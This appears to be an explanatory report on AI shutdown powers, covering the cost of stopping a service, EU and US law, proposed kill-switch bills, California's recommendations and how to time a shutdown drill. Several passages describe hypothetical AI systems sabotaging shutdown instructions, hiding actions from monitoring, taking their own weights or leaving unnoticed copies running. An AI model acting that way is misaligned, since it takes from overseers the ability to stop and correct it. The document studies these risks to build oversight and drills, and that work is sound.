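A company that earns $20 billion a year from an AI service earns about $55 million a day. If the whole service went down for 19 days, as Fable 5 did, the company would lose just over $1 billion. The initial loss would be smaller if customers had paid in advance, but some of them might not come back. The manager who orders the stop can see this cost immediately, but nobody may ever know what harm the stop prevented.

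The more useful a service is, the more people depend on it. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the problem that businesses could lose a model they have built their operations on if the government orders it shut down. Senator Rand Paul has asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. Even if they did not, that software might run on a larger company's model and fail if that model were shut down.

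Shutting down an AI service can also remove protection. When Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5, cyber-defenders who used it lost a tool for finding weaknesses in their own systems, while attackers with other tools could continue. Whether the withdrawal made people safer depends on how much it hindered attackers, and no public evidence settles this.

Competition makes a shutdown even harder. A company that stops alone loses customers to its competitors, and the world may be no safer if they are running similar systems. Governments reason the same way about each other. According to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026), President Trump dismissed fears over AI as a hoax in September and urged American companies to keep advancing to stay ahead of China. In the same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace of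 development, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him. If each company would slow down only when the others did, an agreement could achieve more than asking each to act alone. But an agreement to develop new models more slowly does not determine who can stop a system that is already running.

A less drastic stop needs less evidence to justify it. Suppose that stopping a service would avert $1 billion of damage if an alarm is genuine, and that a full shutdown would cost $50 million if it is false. The shutdown is worth ordering once the chance that the alarm is genuine exceeds

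50 ÷ (50 + 1,000) ≈ 4.8%

If cutting off the agents' tools would prevent the same damage and cost only $5 million, a 0.5% chance of that damage is enough to justify doing it. An operator who can cut off the tools should therefore do so much earlier than they would shut down the whole service, and can save the full shutdown for when cutting off the tools fails.

### What the law requires

Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to halt it in a safe state "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use, such as choosing whom to hire, so a general chatbot does not automatically count.

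This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed it in July. It will now apply to most high-risk uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already have their own safety rules from 2 August 2028. Perez adds that the Act leaves open who may stop the system, when they may stop it, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

Perez examined 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven had binding requirements for stopping an AI system. None of the 40 fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what people must preserve, and when the system may run again. Much of the debate therefore concerns powers that do not yet exist. The count depends on which documents he chose, and it covers only what they require on paper, so even the seven may have little effect.

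In the United States, Congress has not enacted a general power to stop an AI system, and an executive order signed a week before the Fable 5 directive did not create one. The government instead used export controls to make Anthropic stop a system, and it asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied under protest, although its agreements with the government were voluntary.

Members of Congress have introduced or announced several bills, which differ in who would make the decision:

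| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Introduced on 23 July; no sign of a vote |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | The company that developed the system | One senator blocked fast-track passage on 16 September |
| Frontier Act (House) | The Secretary of Commerce | Introduced in July; sponsors updated it in November |
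| SAFE AI Act (House) | The federal government, by targeted emergency powers | Sponsors published an outline on 19 November |
| California's recommendations | State officials, subject to review by a court | Published in November; the legislature would have to pass a law |

The AI Kill Switch Act, listed as H.R. 9917 on 5 Calls' campaign page *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, is the most detailed of these. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it would cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and run by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Those companies would have to be able to refuse new requests, cut off users, reduce a system's computing power, disable particular abilities, or shut the system down completely. They might also have to move the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

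The Homeland Security secretary could issue an order after a "covered incident", such as a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended behaviour that caused ten deaths or $100 million of damage would also qualify. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first restrict access and shut the system down only if that was not enough. The company would carry out the order itself, without giving the government direct access to its servers. It would also preserve the weights and records, and confirm that it had complied.

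Neither of the summer's two emergencies fits this scheme neatly. The incidents that Anadolu Agency lists mostly involve a system that has escaped control, but the government stopped Fable 5 because people could get round its safeguards. The Hugging Face intrusion is closer to the listed incidents, but for several days officials would not have known which company to give the order to.

The penalties would also matter less to the biggest companies. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports fines of up to $2 million a day for violations, rising to $20 million a day for violating an emergency order. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so ignoring an emergency order could cost it nearly 15 times what it earned. But a company with annual revenue above $7.3 billion takes in more each day than the largest fine. It might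 still obey to avoid lawsuits, lost customers or harsher laws, and Anthropic obeyed an order it thought was mistaken.

The bill still appeared to be pending in November, when Kyler (2026), in *Legislation to control AI is promising*, listed it among the proposals before Congress. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

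Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require advanced AI models sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but would let the companies decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Senator Rand Paul blocked it and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused, saying another study could cause further delay. The bill could still go through the ordinary legislative process.

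The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict AI development at a company whose actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This power would be broader than the Kill Switch Act's because it would cover development as well as systems already in use.

California has gone furthest in working out a shutdown procedure, but it has not written one into law either. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down completely. On 18 September 2026, he signed an order that many press reports described as a step towards a kill switch. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that the order did not require any company to install one. Newsom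 gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a report proposing that companies develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and that the state have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News) sets out the conditions. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control. The order would take effect at once, but the company could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure sufficient, lift the order once the immediate danger had passed, and investigate afterwards what happened.

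California's legislators were due back on 7 December and could propose bills from then. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on the trade blog Bureau of AI, reports that the governor-elect intends to work with them on the recommendations, starting in January. The state has no such power until they pass a law.

### The case against a mandatory switch

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to manage to use the Kill Switch Act in time to deal with a cyber intrusion. He thought officials were more likely to misuse it or cause unforeseen problems. The Hugging Face case partly supports him, because the victim stopped the intrusion before anyone in government could have identified the system to shut down. But a case in which the target blocked the intrusion is the most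 favourable one for relying on private defences. A shutdown order could still matter if the agents moved on to other targets and their operator refused to stop them.

A government that can shut down an AI service on security grounds could misuse that power to punish or threaten a company that had criticised it. The Fable 5 directive shows how hard such misuse would be for outsiders to detect, because the government published neither the order nor a specific finding. Opponents of a kill-switch law can say that officials stopped a product without showing that it had done any harm. Supporters can reply that this happened *without* such a law, and that a statute with listed grounds, proportionate measures and court review would restrain officials more than the present arrangement does. That reply is persuasive only if the statute replaces the older powers. Otherwise, officials could still use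 export controls whenever the statute's conditions were inconvenient, and the law would only have given them another power.

Court review also has limits in an emergency. Requiring a judge to approve an order first may delay a justified stop until it is too late. If the order takes effect immediately and a judge hears the case a week later, a company whose service was stopped needlessly will already have lost a week of operation. California's experts chose immediate effect with later review, and tried to limit the harm from needless stops by requiring the least restrictive measure.

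A shutdown control is also a target for attackers. Someone who stole access to it or forged an official order could shut down a service that hospitals and banks rely on. The risk would be greatest if one remote switch could stop every company's systems, but under the Kill Switch Act each company would keep its own controls and carry out the order itself. Companies already have ways of closing accounts and stopping servers, so a duty to maintain them need not open a new route for attackers. The duty might still lead companies to put scattered controls in one place to make a stop faster, which would make that place a better target.

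A company can reduce the risk by requiring two people to approve a full shutdown and by checking any government order through a separate channel, but each check delays the shutdown. If the second person takes 20 minutes to answer the phone, an agent has 20 more minutes to do damage. As a compromise, the company could let any engineer on duty cut off a single agent but require two people to stop the entire service.

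Thierer also warned of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and then stop competing to be safer. This could happen if the standard only required companies to have a shutdown switch. Companies with weak shutdown procedures would still have to improve, though, and companies may not compete much on shutdown anyway, since customers rarely see it. A standard based on how quickly the shutdown works would leave more room for improvement.

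Paul objected that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software throughout the economy. The thresholds in the Kill Switch Act address much of this objection, because few companies spend $100 million on computing power for one system and earn $500 million a year from it. They also mean that a small company, a university exempt as an academic user, or anyone who downloaded published weights could run a model with dangerous abilities without being covered by the law.

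Kyler, who runs an environmental group in Georgia, supports legislation but has the opposite worry from Thierer's, that shutdown requirements might not work on systems that can deceive people. Deception would help a system most before a shutdown, by keeping people from noticing the danger. It would help less once someone had decided to cut the power, unless copies were running where nobody had looked. This is a reason to test whether operators can find every copy and notice problems a system is hiding, as well as whether the switch works.

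### Measuring a shutdown

A company could show inspectors a switch that stops its model in seconds and still be unable to stop the model in an emergency. The Kill Switch Act would allow audits, inspections and forensic reviews, and California's experts want developers to *demonstrate* that they can shut their models down. An independent verifier would need to time the entire process, as an engineer does in a full proof test. The times in this table are invented:

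| Stage | The clock starts when | The clock stops when | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A test agent begins doing something forbidden but harmless | A person or program raises the alarm | 20 minutes |
| Decide | The alarm goes off | Someone with authority orders the stop | 45 minutes |
| Halt | The order goes out | The agent takes its last action | 5 minutes |
| Confirm | The agent takes its last action | A separate check finds nothing still running | 30 minutes |

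In a real emergency the agent would have been active for 70 minutes, of which the switch accounted for five. Halving the time to decide would save more than 22 minutes, compared with five for an instant switch. The time taken to confirm the shutdown also matters if the stop was incomplete. If the operators missed one group of servers, they would discover this only after the 30-minute check and would need another five minutes to stop the rest, so the agent would have been active for 105 minutes.

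As with other shutdown systems, the test should surprise the people who would be on duty in a real incident. It should also include harmless agents that look alarming, and testers should count how often the company shuts these down. Otherwise, a company that shuts everything down at the slightest oddity would get an excellent detection time, and the test wouldn't reveal the needless stops.

The verifier should time the decision by recording who had to agree and how long each of them took, including at night or when the usual manager is away. Bureau of AI recommends documenting who can disable a system, how long it takes and what breaks downstream. Its advice to start with a discussion exercise and then run a live drill is sensible, but the discussion can't measure how long it takes to reach someone who is asleep.

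The verifier should measure the time to halt up to the agent's last action in the outside world, not up to when a control panel shows that it has stopped. The time of that action can be found in records that the agent cannot alter, such as the logs of the services it was using. Each of the four places where a service can be stopped also needs a separate test, because a quick stop at the gateway could hide a failure to revoke an agent's keys.

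Confirming that nothing is still running is the hardest part. The verifier can compare the company's list of servers with the cloud provider's bills and with power use, which might reveal a copy missing from the list. It can also start harmless test tasks throughout the service before the drill and check whether any survive. If it chooses 299 tasks at random and all of them stop, it can be 95% confident that fewer than one task in 100 kept running. A service running a million tasks could still have almost 10,000 left, so this method can detect a shutdown that missed a large share of tasks but cannot prove that everything stopped. It also cannot detect stolen copies of the model.

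A live drill interrupts users. Companies could limit this by testing on a small share of their servers at a quiet hour, with a backup ready, and stopping the whole service only occasionally. They should also measure how long the restart takes. Managers have less reason to hesitate before stopping a service if they know they can safely bring it back in an hour than if they fear losing it for weeks.

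The results also depend on who measures them. Rif Saurous, of the AI testing organisation METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so they will keep working with them. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state's experts suggest that officials consider assigning auditors to companies, and that the state be able to revoke the licence of an auditor that is not independent enough. An independent auditor would still need a standard for judging the times. The Kill Switch Act would require a company to carry out an order "as soon as practicable", and an auditor could not tell from that wording whether 70 minutes is a pass or a failure.
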